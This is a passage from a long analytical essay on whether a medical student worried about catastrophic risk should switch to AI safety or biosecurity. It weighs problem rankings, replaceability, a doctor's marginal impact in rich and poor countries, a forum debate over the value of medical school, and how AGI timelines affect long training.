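The result changes far more if her alternative is an ordinary clinic in a rich country. If the ratio is 80,000 Hours' thousandfold spread and she still has half the leverage, she would need only a 1-in-500 chance of a useful role. Leaving looks obvious when she compares AI with the clinic, but much less so when she compares it with the best use of a medical background. The clinic still has some value to someone worried about AI, because a doctor can donate to AI safety.

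Counting failure as zero is harsh, since it treats an unsuccessful attempt as a wasted career. Suppose the student has forty working years, spends one of them trying to get into AI, and goes back to biosecurity if she fails. With a ratio of 30 and a 5 per cent chance of success, she can expect the equivalent of about 66 years of biosecurity work, compared with 40 if she never tries. Even with a ratio of 3, the attempt roughly breaks even. So a year's trial can be justified even when the same estimates make leaving for good look like a bad choice, provided she can go back.

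### Doubt about the ranking

A problem usually reaches the top of a ranking partly because it is important and partly because someone overestimated its importance. The more extreme an estimate is, and the weaker the evidence behind it, the more a careful person should adjust it towards what she would have guessed beforehand.

Suppose the student would have guessed that two serious threats to humanity are about equally worth working on, and trusts that guess as much as she trusts Carey's estimate. A compromise halfway between 1 and 30, on a scale where equal steps multiply, is about 5.5. The break-even chance then rises from 7 per cent to about 37 per cent. (Averaging over the remaining uncertainty would lower it somewhat, because the ratio has more room to be wrong upwards than downwards.)

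It also matters which field she is unsure about. She might think AI work is equally likely to be worth 30 times as much as biosecurity work or the same amount. If her doubt is about AI, biosecurity work is worth 1 and AI work is worth either 30 or 1, an average of 15.5. With half the leverage and a 10 per cent chance of a role, switching is then worth 0.78. If her doubt is about biosecurity, AI work is worth 30 and biosecurity work is worth either 1 or 30, an average of 15.5. AI work is then worth less than twice as much on average, so with half the leverage, switching would do less good than staying even if she were certain of getting a job in AI.

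### Crowded fields

The value of one more person also falls as a field grows. 80,000 Hours thinks returns are roughly logarithmic, so each doubling of a field produces about the same amount of progress. By that rule, the 100th person to join adds about 100 times as much as the 10,000th. If AI safety has grown tenfold since Carey made his estimate, and biosecurity has stayed the same size, a ratio of 30 has fallen to 3. New evidence that AI is more dangerous or that safety work is more effective would raise the ratio again.

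It is hard to measure how crowded a field is. 80,000 Hours compares around $10 billion a year for preventing the worst pandemics with under $100 million for AI alignment, roughly a hundredfold gap. But it also cites an estimate by Gregory Lewis, a doctor who studies biological risk, that only about $1 billion a year goes to reducing the most catastrophic biological risks once spending is adjusted for quality, which would make the gap roughly tenfold. These figures are also several years old, so they are not a reliable guide to today's ratio.

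Crowding can also be a good reason to leave a doctorate. Ben Garfinkel was considering one in physics but thought the field already had so many extremely able people that he would struggle to add much. He tried research on global priorities in a temporary position and then switched to it. He later developed important criticisms of the arguments for prioritising AI, which shows that someone who changes career can help improve the ranking of problems.

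### Who would have done the job otherwise

How much a new recruit adds to AI safety also depends on how good the next candidate would have been. 80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds?* (2019) uses a simple spreadsheet model to explore how large the gap between the two might be. The model draws groups of imaginary applicants at random and compares the best with the second best.

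How much an employer loses when its best applicant turns the job down depends on how ability varies. Heights roughly follow a normal distribution, and nobody is ten times as tall as anyone else. If ability at a job works the same way, the gap between the top two applicants shrinks as more people apply and levels off at around 0.3 standard deviations, so the employer loses little by hiring the second best. Incomes are closer to a log-normal distribution, in which most people are near the bottom and a few are far above everyone else. If ability works like that, a bigger pool is more likely to include someone exceptional, and in the model the gap between the top two grows as more people apply, so strong competition can make the best candidate harder to replace.

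This should encourage an outstanding applicant more than a borderline one. When an organisation hires ten people at once, the gap between the tenth and eleventh applicants is only a twentieth of the gap between the first and second, even under the log-normal model. A former medical student who narrowly gets in is probably closer to the tenth than the first. If there are 100 applicants and ability is normally distributed, someone two standard deviations above the average has only about a 10 per cent chance of being the best.

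80,000 Hours is very unsure which distribution fits real jobs. Some evidence points to a normal distribution even in complex work such as medicine, but the organisation suspects that the spread at the top is much wider in creative research. Real applicants may also differ less than those in the model, because people who would be terrible at a job don't apply and the most talented look for more senior ones. Employers also misjudge applicants, and the gaps shrank when 80,000 Hours added such errors to the model.

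Employers in effective altruism seem to think the gap between their first and second choice for a post is large. One reading of their survey answers puts it at about a third of the value of the post. If that figure is taken literally, an employer would be just as happy with the first choice working two thirds of the hours, for the same pay, as with the second choice working full time. That gap seems too large for a junior job with many good applicants, and the evidence is thin. Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 talent need survey* had answers from 25 people at an effective altruist gathering and from seven other organisations.

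What the runner-up does next can matter more than the difference between the two candidates. Suppose the former medical student does work worth 100 a year and the runner-up would have done work worth 90. If the runner-up leaves the field for a job worth 10, hiring the student adds 20. If the runner-up instead takes a safety job that would otherwise have stayed empty, and does work worth 80 there, hiring the student adds 90. So replaceability greatly reduces the value of switching when the field is short of jobs, but only slightly when it is short of people. A fair comparison must also account for replaceability in the biosecurity job she would have taken instead.

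### When the work does harm

Work on AI can also backfire, and mistakes do more harm when the problem is more important. 80,000 Hours asked experts whether people who want to reduce AI risk should take jobs that advance AI capabilities, and the experts disagreed with one another.

For the student with a ratio of 30, half the leverage and a 10 per cent chance of a useful role, the value of switching was 1.5. If she also has a 5 per cent chance of ending up in a role that does as much harm as the useful one does good, that value falls to 0.75, and staying becomes the better choice. Poor fit makes this risk worse, because someone who understands the field badly is less likely to notice whether her role is useful or harmful.

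### Stacking multipliers

Lewis argues against staying in medicine. He compares Alice, who tries to do as much good as she can as a doctor, with Bob, who tries to do as much good as he can in any job. He says Alice typically achieves less than a hundredth of what Bob does. Alice can choose a better hospital or specialty, but these choices multiply a small impact by small factors. Bob can also change his profession and the problem he works on, and each good choice multiplies the effect of the others.

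*Effectiveness is a conjunction of multipliers* shows how quickly these factors compound, using the example of Ana, an imaginary software engineer who spends a tenth of her $150,000 salary on socks for her colleagues. Giving the socks to a homeless person with an income of $5,000 would do 40 times as much good, and giving them to the poorest people in the world would do 10 times as much good as that. Further multipliers come from better charities, a higher salary, larger donations and a risky attempt to found a charity or make a fortune. Together, all these steps would do about 20 million times as much good as the original gift. If Ana takes every step except the last, which would multiply her impact by 10, she loses 90 per cent of the good she could have done.

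Readers of the essay doubted the total. One reply argued that the real differences are far smaller once uncertainty and indirect effects are counted. Another guessed that the indirect effects of giving colleagues socks are probably at least a thousandth as large as the effects of founding a charity, which would cut a 20-million-fold difference to a thousandfold one at most. A thousandfold difference is still well above the hundredfold one Lewis needs.

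But a student who accepts the argument has to count every multiplier, including those below 1. A 10 per cent chance of a useful role is a multiplier of 0.1, and half the leverage is a multiplier of 0.5. Together they reduce the advantage of the better problem by 95 per cent. Lewis's argument is a good reason for Alice to stop insisting on being a doctor, but it isn't a reason to choose AI over pandemics, and Lewis himself works on biological risk.

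He also allows for exceptions, such as jobs in clinical trials where a medical background is crucial. He is suspicious when doctors claim to be exceptions, because people like to find reasons to keep a career they love. That suspicion is fair, but a student who is excited about AI can also fool herself into leaving.

### Spreading people across problems

80,000 Hours suggests that a community trying to solve global problems might put about 50 per cent of its people on the top issues, 30 per cent on secondary ones and 20 per cent on thirty or more others. Each field has a few especially good opportunities a year, and somebody should be there to take them. People who work on a neglected problem may find that it deserves a higher ranking, and a community that already has experts in many fields can react faster if its priorities change.

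Longtermists who want almost everyone to work on AI reject this kind of portfolio because they expect AI to remain a much higher priority than other problems even as more people work on it. They also expect poor fit to be rare, since AI safety needs managers, writers, designers and people with political influence as well as programmers. A medical student would therefore have more roles to choose from, but she would compete for them with people who have spent years managing, writing or designing. Her training gives her little advantage over them, though it might give her a real advantage in biosecurity.

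When people can coordinate, comparative advantage matters as well as how good each person is at a job. EA Forum's *Personal fit* notes that a career with lower fit may then do more for the community. For example, after allowing for the importance of each problem, a medical student might do 8 units of good in AI and 6 in biosecurity, while a computer scientist might do 7 in AI and 1 in biosecurity. The medical student is better at both jobs and would do more good in AI. But if there is one job in each field, the pair achieve 13 units when she takes biosecurity and 9 when she takes AI. She should take the biosecurity job if the computer scientist will take the AI job, and the AI job if nobody else will take it.

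## What a medical training is worth to someone who will not practise

A student who leaves medicine gives up the chance to treat patients and whatever her training would have brought her in other work. Gregory Lewis, who applied to medical school at 17 because he wanted to help people, later tried to estimate how much a doctor in a rich country helps patients. He left clinical practice and now works on biological risk.

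### What one more doctor adds

In *How many lives does a doctor save?*, Lewis (2015) divided the total health benefit of medicine by the number of doctors. British life expectancy rose from about 47 in 1900 to 80, but most experts attribute most of this rise to better food, wealth, education and hygiene. To estimate medicine's share, Lewis used figures from the researcher John Bunker, who took the benefits of common treatments from clinical trials and applied them to everyone with the disease. On these figures, medicine gives the average person about 4.5 extra years of life, after subtracting the harm that treatment causes. It also gives five years free of disability, which Lewis counted as 2.5 years of healthy life. Multiplying the total of seven healthy years by 62.6 million people and dividing by 172,000 doctors gives about 2,550 healthy years per doctor, or roughly 90 lives.

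One more doctor adds far less than that average, because the existing doctors already do the most valuable work. Lewis explains in 80,000 Hours' *How many lives does a doctor save? (Part 2)* that when he stopped practising, the remaining doctors took over his most important tasks and dropped the least important of their own. Even a trauma surgeon who saves lives every week is usually doing work that another surgeon would otherwise have done.

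In the original series, three comparisons between countries gave estimates of 645 to 950 healthy years for one more British medical career, and Lewis settled on 760. Benjamin Todd then adjusted this for replaceability. He estimated that each extra person willing to be a doctor adds about 0.6 of a doctor, because a larger supply holds down pay and lets the National Health Service hire a few more. He raised the effective gain to 0.8 of a doctor to account for slightly better selection, which left about 600 healthy years, or 20 lives.

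Lewis revised the series in 2023 and measured health in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs). One DALY is a year of healthy life lost to illness or early death, so doctors do good by averting them. He fitted a curve to data from many countries:

DALYs lost per 100,000 people each year = 25,060 + 500,000 ÷ (8.96 + doctors per 100,000 people)

(His footnote has 50,000 instead of 500,000, but only the larger number reproduces his results.) Britain has about 300 doctors per 100,000 people. One more doctor lowers the total from 26,678 to 26,673 DALYs, averting about 5 DALYs a year.

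Countries with more doctors are also richer, and wealth improves health in many other ways. When Lewis allowed for wealth, education, sanitation and inequality, the figure fell to about 2.5 DALYs a year and was not statistically significant. He suggested dividing it by at least two because nurses, laboratory staff and others deserve some of the credit, and by at least two again because another applicant would have taken the place at medical school. His final guess was about one DALY a year.

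The table shows how far the estimates have fallen. The revised figure for the average doctor comes from 80,000 Hours' *How many lives does a doctor save? (Part 1)*, where Lewis counts 30 DALYs as one life.

| Estimate for a British doctor | Healthy years over a career | Lives |
|---|---|---|
| Average doctor, original series | about 2,600 | 90 |
| One more doctor, original series, after replaceability | 600 | 20 |
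| Average doctor, revised series | 2,100 | 70 |
| One more doctor, from the curve | 200 | 7 |
| The same, allowing for wealth and other causes | 100 | about 3 |
| The same, after credit to other staff and replaceability | about 40 | 1–2 |

Using several methods, Lewis estimates in *How much good does a doctor do?* that one more doctor averts between 3 and 15 DALYs a year. On every estimate, one more doctor in a rich country adds much less than the average doctor. Lewis expects better methods to lower the figure further. He may be right, but the data are weak evidence either way. There are only about 200 countries to compare, and wealth, schooling, sanitation and the number of doctors all rise together. A result that isn't statistically significant could mean that one more doctor adds nothing, or that the data are too noisy to show what she adds.

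Exceptional skill changes the number of lives a doctor saves less than people expect. In 80,000 Hours' *How many lives does a doctor save? (Part 3)*, Lewis imagines a heart surgeon whose patients die 2 per cent of the time instead of the usual 20. She is ten times better by that measure, but she saves only 18 more patients in every hundred, and she still operates on one at a time.

The last correction in the table doesn't fully apply to someone already in medical school, because her place may go unfilled if she leaves halfway through. For her, 2.5 DALYs a year is a better starting point, which comes to 100 DALYs over forty years. At about $5,000 per life saved, the figure Lewis takes from the charity evaluator GiveWell, a donation of $17,000 would do as much good. If these estimates are roughly right, a student who leaves could make up for her entire clinical career in a rich country with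 a few years of modest giving. Lewis adds that this would no longer hold if everyone took his advice, since a country short of doctors would gain a lot from each new one.

### Working where doctors are scarce

High Impact Medicine, a group that helps medical students and doctors find ways to do more good, started in Britain around the beginning of 2022. When its organisers published an account of their first six months, Lewis objected that "high-impact medicine" was nearly a contradiction in terms. The organisers replied that a doctor in a low-income country, especially one who also trains local staff, probably does 100 to 1,000 times as much good as a junior doctor in a big city in a rich country.

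Lewis thought the upper end implausible but worked out what would follow from a multiplier of 300. A doctor who averts 2 DALYs a year in a rich country would avert 600 in a poor one. He counted 40 DALYs per life here, because the charities in question mostly save young children, so 600 DALYs is equivalent to saving 15 lives a year. He reckoned a donor could match that with about $70,000 a year, which he thought a doctor who earned to give could donate.

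That is true of some doctors but not most. The average American doctor earns about $200,000, so $70,000 is more than a third of her pay before tax. In Lewis's original series, the average British doctor earned about £70,000, so she would have to give away most of it. If the multiplier were 300, many British doctors would do more good by moving abroad than by donating.

Lewis's own estimates for poor countries are much lower. He made them by applying the model behind his figure of 2.5 DALYs for Britain to places with fewer doctors.

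| Country | Doctors per 100,000 people | DALYs averted by one more doctor each year | Donation that does as much good as 40 years of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 300 | 2.5 | $17,000 |
| United States | 260 | 3 | $20,000 |
| India | 70 | 14 | $93,000 |
| Kenya | 20 | 62 | $413,000 |
| Burundi | 10 | 141 | $940,000 |

On these numbers, a doctor in Burundi does about 56 times as much good as one in Britain, and a donor could match her by giving less than $25,000 a year. But the figure for Burundi depends heavily on the model. The simple curve, which does not account for wealth, puts it at more than 1,300 DALYs a year, over nine times the figure used here.

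Lewis also suspected that poor countries need community health workers more than they need highly trained doctors. *When a Doctor Falls from the Sky* (Okeke, 2023) tested something close to this in Nigeria, in communities where midlevel workers had been running the local health centres. Communities were randomly assigned to get a new doctor, an additional midlevel worker, or no one. According to a summary by the American Economic Association, a recently trained doctor lowered the share of babies who died in their first week by 0.5 to 0.8 percentage points, while an additional midlevel worker made no difference.

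If such a health centre handled 500 births a year, a number invented for illustration, the doctor would save between 2.5 and 4 newborns a year. At 30 DALYs each, that is 75 to 120 DALYs, which falls between Lewis's figures for Kenya and Burundi. The real benefit could be several times larger, because this leaves out everyone else the doctor treats and a newborn who survives has much more than 30 years to gain. The experiment is much better evidence than a comparison between countries, because the doctors were assigned at random. But a student in Berlin or London can't learn from it what she would achieve in a place where she doesn't speak the language.

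A New Zealand doctor who spent years running rural health centres in northern Uganda came to a view closer to Lewis's. He compared the cost-effectiveness of several ways to provide care and concluded that tiny centres with a single nurse could probably do more good than larger facilities or his own work as a doctor. He and a Ugandan colleague have since opened about 60 of them, which have treated 350,000 patients. The two cases are compatible, because the Ugandan centres opened in places with no good health care, where one nurse makes a great difference, while the Nigerian centres already had midlevel staff but lacked a doctor.

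### Whether clinical experience helps elsewhere

High Impact Medicine's second answer to Lewis matters more to a student who doesn't want to treat patients anywhere. Its organisers argued that doctors can influence health policy, sometimes while still working in a hospital, and that policymakers often want to hear from clinicians. They also said that several of the successful former doctors on Lewis's list thought their medical training had helped them.

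Lewis had already offered a different explanation in his first comment. He wrote that medical schools select able, conscientious and altruistic people, who can do a lot of good in other work. On this view, former doctors succeed because of qualities they had before they trained. In his reply to the organisers, he imagined lawyers finding that their most useful jobs depend on their legal training, and accountants finding that theirs require little more than being good with numbers. He thought medicine was more like the accountants' case.

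The success of former doctors fits both explanations. Telling them apart would require a study that followed equally able people who did and did not go to medical school, and neither side had one. Individual cases show only that the training isn't essential. Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, who developed the first polio vaccines, had trained as doctors, but Maurice Hilleman, who developed about 40 vaccines, had not.

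The time training takes is easier to estimate. Lewis reckoned that qualifying as a doctor and working as a junior one, before or alongside a PhD, adds about five years to a researcher's training. Medical training is worthwhile only if it improves her later research enough to make up for those years. A scientist who keeps seeing patients two days a week also gives up 40 per cent of her research time.

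High Impact Medicine said it was not advising anyone to enter medicine, only helping people who were already there. Lewis answered that advice for the two groups can't differ much, because it would be odd if medicine were a poor choice for a 17-year-old applicant but a good one for an 18-year-old in her first year.

The group's results so far are small. Its main activity was an eight-week reading programme. *Development and evaluation of an extra-curricular programme* (Bansal, Pusey and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a way to introduce medical professionals to careers with a large social impact. Fifty-four people took part in the first round. Most of the 42 who answered a survey said the programme had at least a moderate effect on how they thought about their careers, but people often say this at the end of a course they enjoyed. According to High Impact Medicine's *July 2023 Impact Survey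 Findings* (2023), by August 2023 the group knew of at least four career changes it had helped bring about. One doctor had co-founded a global health charity and another had gone to work for one. It is unclear whether either doctor needed medical training for the new job.

### The Berlin student's defence and reversal

The Berlin student, who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum as timfarkas, accepted Lewis's conclusion about clinical practice. In July 2022 he asked separately whether becoming a doctor does a lot of good, whether going to medical school does, and whether effective altruists should recruit medical students. He defined a high-impact career as one in the top 1 per cent or less. He gave a confidence level for each of his main claims, after about a minute's thought on each.

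| The student's claim | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Clinical practice alone is generally not a high-impact career | 95% |
| Medical school can be a foundation for many high-impact careers outside the clinic | 90% |
| Medical school can be a high-impact choice for some students who want to do the most good | 80% |
| A medical graduate's impact is safer than an early specialist's if the movement's priorities or funding change | 80% |
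| Recruiting in some medical schools can be a good use of effective altruists' money | 80% |
| Recruiting in all medical schools can be | 65% |

He admitted that he was probably biased. He was a medical student and had founded High Impact Medicine's Berlin group, so his choices made sense only if medical school was one of the best routes to doing good.

He thought the basic science in a medical degree was useful for work on pandemics, global health and mental health, though someone working on pandemics would never need to diagnose an obscure skin disease. Medical students also learn to turn laboratory findings into treatments that work in complicated patients, which he thought other degrees neglect. In Germany they can start straight after school and finish with a medical doctorate in about six years, compared with seven or eight for a bachelor's degree and a PhD. He thought the choice of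 city mattered more for making contacts than the choice of subject.

He saw one serious danger for a student who doesn't intend to practise, which is that leaving for more abstract work will take a deliberate effort. Nearly everyone around her will become a doctor, the job offers will be good, and she may come to enjoy helping patients she can see.

Ryan Carey, the doctor who moved to AI safety, thought the student was far too optimistic. He wrote that the non-clinical years make up only about half of a medical degree, and that only about half of that time goes to fundamental science. About a quarter of the degree is therefore science, so six years of medicine contain about a year and a half of it, half as much as a three-year science degree. Much of the rest is clinical medicine, anatomy, drugs, ethics and law.

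Carey also denied that medicine keeps options open. He called it a narrow degree with few optional courses and a heavy workload that leaves less time for anything else. If the movement discovered a new top priority, he expected it to be far from medicine, as AI risk had been. He hadn't found the title of doctor very useful, especially outside Australia and Germany, because employers cared more about whether he could do the job. He added that a medical doctorate doesn't give access to many of the opportunities that a PhD does. He reckoned that leaving medical school early to study something useful would have saved him about six years.

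The student replied that Carey was describing a different kind of medical school. Only 9 of the 40 modules in the student's five theoretical years focused on specific diseases, and 15 per cent of his modules were entirely optional. He had a lighter workload than friends who studied science at Oxford or ETH Zurich, so he had time to run a student group and work as a research assistant. He also argued that any researcher has to learn far more about their specialty than a degree can teach, and that Carey himself had entered AI safety with a medical degree.

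Carey thought 15 per cent was very little and warned that the workload might rise steeply in the clinical years. He called medical classes "approximately useless" for this kind of work. That goes too far for work on pandemics, where physiology and the study of infection are plainly relevant, but his claim is stronger for AI. His own career shows that a doctor can move into AI work, but he thinks he would have got there at least five years earlier with a computer science degree.

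The student conceded that physics and biology might be broader than medicine, and therefore better preparation for a priority nobody has thought of yet. He said the exchange might lead him to apply to universities abroad after all.

They also disagreed about money. The student worried that the movement depended on a handful of technology philanthropists and that a scandal could damage it. Carey answered that a general loss of funding would require half a dozen billionaires to lose 95 per cent of their wealth at once, which he thought implausible. FTX collapsed that November, and Sam Bankman-Fried lost his fortune. Other large donors remained, so there was no general loss of funding, but the student had been right to take both dangers seriously. How much a licence is worth as insurance against them depends on how much training remains.

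Later the student withdrew his recommendation and said he planned to transfer, because he now ranked misaligned AI above everything else. He said this was mainly because his epistemic and moral views had changed. He did not say that he had been wrong about the modules, the workload or the doctorate, and he promised to explain his reasons more fully.

He had already given the condition for this change of mind in his original post. He wrote that anyone confident that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches humans across most cognitive work, would arrive within two to four decades should not expect medical school to have a high impact, and that the same went for most subjects unrelated to AI safety. His formula gave by far the most weight to the importance of the problem, so a new view about AI was enough to outweigh everything he had said in favour of his degree. His claim that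 medicine prepares people well for some important careers could still be true, but he no longer thought those were the careers to prepare for.

### Where the training matters for catastrophic risk

A medical background helps in biosecurity, but probably less than a student would hope. Lewis occasionally finds his own useful in his work on biological risk, and found it somewhat more useful in public health. Many of his colleagues in both fields do well without one. Doctors know how hospitals diagnose infections and what happens on a ward when too many patients arrive at once, but designing vaccines or detecting new viruses requires much more biology than most doctors know.

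Clinical trials offer a stronger reason to qualify. A new vaccine or antiviral must be tested in people, and a doctor must take responsibility for the participants' medical care, so some of the staff need a licence. Speeding up a trial can also do a lot of good. Lewis points out that polio used to paralyse hundreds of thousands of people a year, so bringing the vaccine forward by one week would have spared thousands of them.

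Health policy lies somewhere in between. In their joint career profile, Probably Good and High Impact Medicine write that many people regard medicine as one of the best ways into public health. Some roles, including some at organisations such as the Gates Foundation, require clinical experience. But doctors who move into public health commonly take a master's degree in it as well, and people with degrees in economics or the natural sciences can also enter the field. The two organisations warn people who haven't yet started medicine that other degrees may teach the most relevant skills in less time.

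A medical training adds little to work on misaligned AI itself. Lewis says that work on transformative AI, meaning AI capable enough to change civilisation, isn't really related to medicine. Medicine has some relevance to the risk that AI could help people make biological weapons, because someone has to judge whether a system's answers would be useful to an attacker. A doctor could help with that, though a virologist would often be a better judge. A student who wants to combine her training with a concern about AI should probably consider work on this risk first.

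The public trusts doctors a great deal, but in *If you want to save lives should you study medicine* (2015), 80,000 Hours found that few doctors seem to turn that trust into much influence. A medical training may therefore be of little help to someone who wants to warn politicians about AI. 80,000 Hours also judged doctors' options outside medicine to be good, but unimpressive for the time, effort and money the training takes. Both judgements are more than ten years old, but the training has not become much shorter.

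### How law and economics compare

The Berlin student saw a degree as a way to exchange time for knowledge, credentials and contacts. The same view applies to a law degree or a doctorate in economics. The entries below are rough judgements for someone who wants to leave the usual career path.

| | Medicine | Law | Economics doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge that transfers | Strong for pandemics and global health, weak for AI | Strong for regulation, liability and contracts, but mostly within one country | Strong for data analysis and policy evaluation in many fields |
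| Credential outside the usual career | Essential for some trial and health posts, otherwise a general sign of ability | Essential for some government legal posts, respected in policy | Essential for most academic posts, respected in research and government |
| Contacts | Doctors, hospitals, health officials | Law firms, courts, civil servants | Academics, ministries, central banks |
| Usual time | 5–6 years for the degree in Britain and Germany, more in the United States | About 5 years to qualify as a solicitor in England | 3–7 years after earlier degrees |

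Legal training is more directly useful for work on AI than medical training is. Governments that want to control dangerous AI have to write rules, decide who pays for damage and settle what inspectors may demand from a company. A law student can start on these problems at university, perhaps in a dissertation. Much of her course will still be about land, wills and family disputes. A lawyer who knows English liability law well may also know little about American liability law, which matters more for companies based in California. Carey is sceptical of the idea that law, philosophy or mathematics is valuable because it teaches people how to think. Supporters of almost every degree make a similar claim, so it's a poor reason to choose one over another.

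Someone who chooses a doctorate in economics gives up the professional licence but gains more flexible skills. Probably Good and High Impact Medicine recommend an economics degree as a background for epidemiology and other public health work that relies on data, and point out that it also leads to careers well outside health. Okeke's experiment, which he published in an economics journal, is an example of how useful economics can be in health. A health ministry could learn more about the value of a doctor from it than from most doctors. Economists could use the same methods to find out whether a rule for AI companies has reduced accidents. The methods would help much less with studying what goes on inside an AI system, which requires mathematics and programming.

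An economist can change subject more easily than a doctor can. But a doctorate trains people mainly to write for other academics, and years can pass before anyone acts on what they write. One first-year doctoral student in economics chose the course because the skills would be useful for many kinds of research, then began to wonder whether more direct and urgent work would have been better.

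## Whether a long training ends before AI transforms the world

People who worry about AI risk use "timelines" to mean their probabilities of when AGI or transformative AI will arrive. If it arrives before a student has qualified, she may be too late to help. A German medical degree takes about six years, and specialist training brings the total to about twelve.

Alex Lawsen, then an adviser at 80,000 Hours, argued in *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* (2023) that students are making a mistake when they compare their graduation year with a predicted year for AGI. He thought they would learn more by asking how well a particular doctorate suited them.

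### Lawsen's six-year delay

Lawsen took his example from Metaculus, a website whose users forecast future events. The median date on its question about AGI was July 2027, so users thought AGI was about as likely to come before then as after. But they thought there was only a 7 per cent chance that it would come in 2027. They gave a 25 per cent chance that it would come before August 2024 and an 11 per cent chance that it would not come before 2050. A student who planned for AGI in 2027 would have been preparing for something the forecasters thought unlikely.

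He then worked out how much a six-year delay starting in early 2023 would reduce the value of the student's career. Metaculus users gave a 41 per cent chance that AGI would arrive after January 2029. They also gave a 9 per cent chance that some system already met the question's conditions, leaving a 91 per cent chance that none did. If AGI had not yet arrived, the chance that the student would finish before it did was therefore 41 ÷ 91, or 45 per cent. If work done after AGI is worth nothing, the delay leaves her career with 45 per cent of its value. The training makes up for that if it multiplies her impact by more than about 2.2.

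Lawsen added that nobody can forecast AGI reliably, so a careful person should spread the probabilities even more widely than Metaculus users did.

His calculation multiplies the value of a career by the chance of starting it in time, but leaves out how long the career then lasts. This makes the delay look worse than it is. A student who starts work at once gets only two useful years if AGI arrives in two years, but 27 if it arrives in 27, and training takes up six of those. Most of her expected working years therefore come from the slower scenarios. If we count expected years over a forty-year career, interpolating linearly between the published Metaculus figures, a student who trains first keeps roughly 60 per cent of the value instead of 45. The training then has to multiply her impact by only about 1.6 to make up for the delay.

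### A general model of delay

The same reasoning works for any forecast. Suppose that each year there is a chance *h* that all later work becomes moot, because AI has either taken over or made the work unnecessary. The student has *T* years until she retires, and training delays her useful work by *d* years. The chance that her work still matters after *t* years is (1 − *h*)ᵗ. Adding up these chances, with and without the delay, gives

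share of value kept = ((1 − *h*)ᵈ − (1 − *h*)ᵀ) ÷ (1 − (1 − *h*)ᵀ)

If there is a 10 per cent chance each year that AI transforms the world, and she has forty years until retirement, she can expect about 9.9 useful years if she starts now and 5.2 if she starts in six years. Waiting leaves her with 52 per cent of those years, so training must make each remaining year 1.9 times as valuable for her to break even. The table shows the share she keeps for three lengths of delay and, in brackets, the multiplier she needs to break even.

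| Delay | AI never makes the work moot | 3% chance a year | 10% chance a year | 20% chance a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 90% (1.1) | 84% (1.2) | 65% (1.5) | 41% (2.4) |
| 6 years | 85% (1.2) | 76% (1.3) | 52% (1.9) | 26% (3.8) |
| 12 years | 70% (1.4) | 57% (1.8) | 27% (3.7) | 7% (15) |

For a six-year delay, raising the yearly chance from 3 to 20 per cent roughly triples the multiplier she needs. Lawsen thinks personal fit can easily matter more than that, which is plausible for research, where the best people produce many times as much as the average. But for a twelve-year delay the multiplier rises about eightfold, and few courses make anyone's work fifteen times as valuable. So his conclusion is much safer for a doctorate than for full medical training.

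For some students, the date of AGI doesn't affect the choice. If Ryan Carey is right that medical classes are nearly useless for work on AI, a student heading for that work should not spend six years on them even if AGI never comes. She would lose 15 per cent of her career and gain almost nothing. A student who wants a clinical-trial post that requires a licence can't skip the training to start early. Timelines matter most to students whose training would improve their work moderately, perhaps by a factor of 1.3 to 4.

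The relevant delay is also the difference in time between the two routes to useful work, which can be much shorter than the training. A student who leaves medicine may need a three-year computing degree before she can do anything useful about AI. If finishing medicine would take six years and prepare her for biosecurity, staying would delay her useful work by only three years. If AI has a 10 per cent chance of transforming the world each year, staying would have 72 per cent of the expected value of leaving, before accounting for differences in the importance of the two problems or her fit for them.

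Real forecasts don't have a constant yearly chance. Suppose a student thinks the true yearly chance is equally likely to be 3 or 20 per cent. If she starts work now, she can expect about 23 useful years in the slow case and 5 in the fast one. After a six-year delay, she would keep 76 per cent of those years in the slow case and 26 per cent in the fast one. Overall she would keep about 67 per cent, rather than the simple average of 51 per cent, because the slow case contributes far more years to the total. This calculation is a precise version of Lawsen's advice to use a whole distribution, but it assumes that a year of work is worth the same whenever she does it.

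### Todd's objection and Lawsen's replies

Benjamin Todd questioned that assumption in a comment on Lawsen's post. He thought the AI safety community was growing by at least 40 per cent a year, and would probably still be growing by 10 to 20 per cent or more when the danger arrived. That would make a year's work on building the community about 10 to 20 per cent more valuable if it were done one year earlier. He estimated that an extra year of work now could be worth three to ten times as much as one in ten years' time.

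Todd also argued that some research has to happen in sequence. A hundred people working for one year will achieve much less than ten people working for ten years, because a researcher can't design the second experiment until she has seen the results of the first. He accepted that moving the median forecast for AGI from 25 years away to 20 would make little difference to a student, but he thought the probability she gives to AGI within ten years could make a large difference.

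Lawsen agreed that a fuller model should include this effect, but he pointed to others in the opposite direction. People working just before AGI can draw on a much better picture of what it will be like. An experienced research leader may become more useful as a field fills with beginners who need direction. Work done after AGI probably has some value too, especially if the definition of AGI is undemanding.

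His most important reply was that a doctorate mostly replaces the junior years of a career, not the later, more productive ones. Someone who goes straight into a job spends those first few years learning the basics. The delay therefore means less lost output than missing the same number of average years.

How much these points matter depends on the numbers, but neither man put them into a complete model. The table shows the results of such a model for a six-year training, changing one assumption at a time.

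| Assumption | Multiplier needed at 3% a year | At 10% a year | At 20% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year of work before AI arrives is worth the same, and later work nothing | 1.3 | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| Work loses value as the field grows by 10% a year | 2.1 | 3.3 | 6.8 |
| Work loses value as the field grows by 20% a year | 3.6 | 5.6 | 11 |
| The first six years without training are worth half as much as later ones | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
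| Work after AI arrives is worth a tenth as much as work before | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.9 |

Todd's objection has a large effect on the multiplier the training needs. If AI safety grows by 10 per cent a year, the multiplier nearly doubles, and at 20 per cent it about triples. But no field can grow that fast indefinitely. Forty years of growth at 20 per cent would make AI safety almost 1,500 times its present size, so the figures for slow arrival are too high. The figures for early arrival are more realistic, because the growth only has to last a few years.

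The last row also has a surprisingly strong effect. If work after the arrival of AI keeps even a tenth of its value, the multiplier at a 20 per cent yearly chance falls from 3.8 to 1.9, and the differences between timelines matter much less. No one knows whether it would keep that much. It would be worth nothing if a misaligned system had killed everyone, and very little if an aligned one could do the same work better. It could be worth a good deal if the forecast's milestone were only an early stage of a long transition.

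Todd replied that Lawsen had given good reasons for valuing later work, and that he himself should have mentioned them. Another commenter still thought Lawsen had not justified his title. The commenter argued that most estimates of when AGI would arrive had moved earlier, so the number of people who should do doctorates had probably fallen, and each applicant should need to be a better fit than before. Lawsen thought this number had changed less than the commenter suggested.

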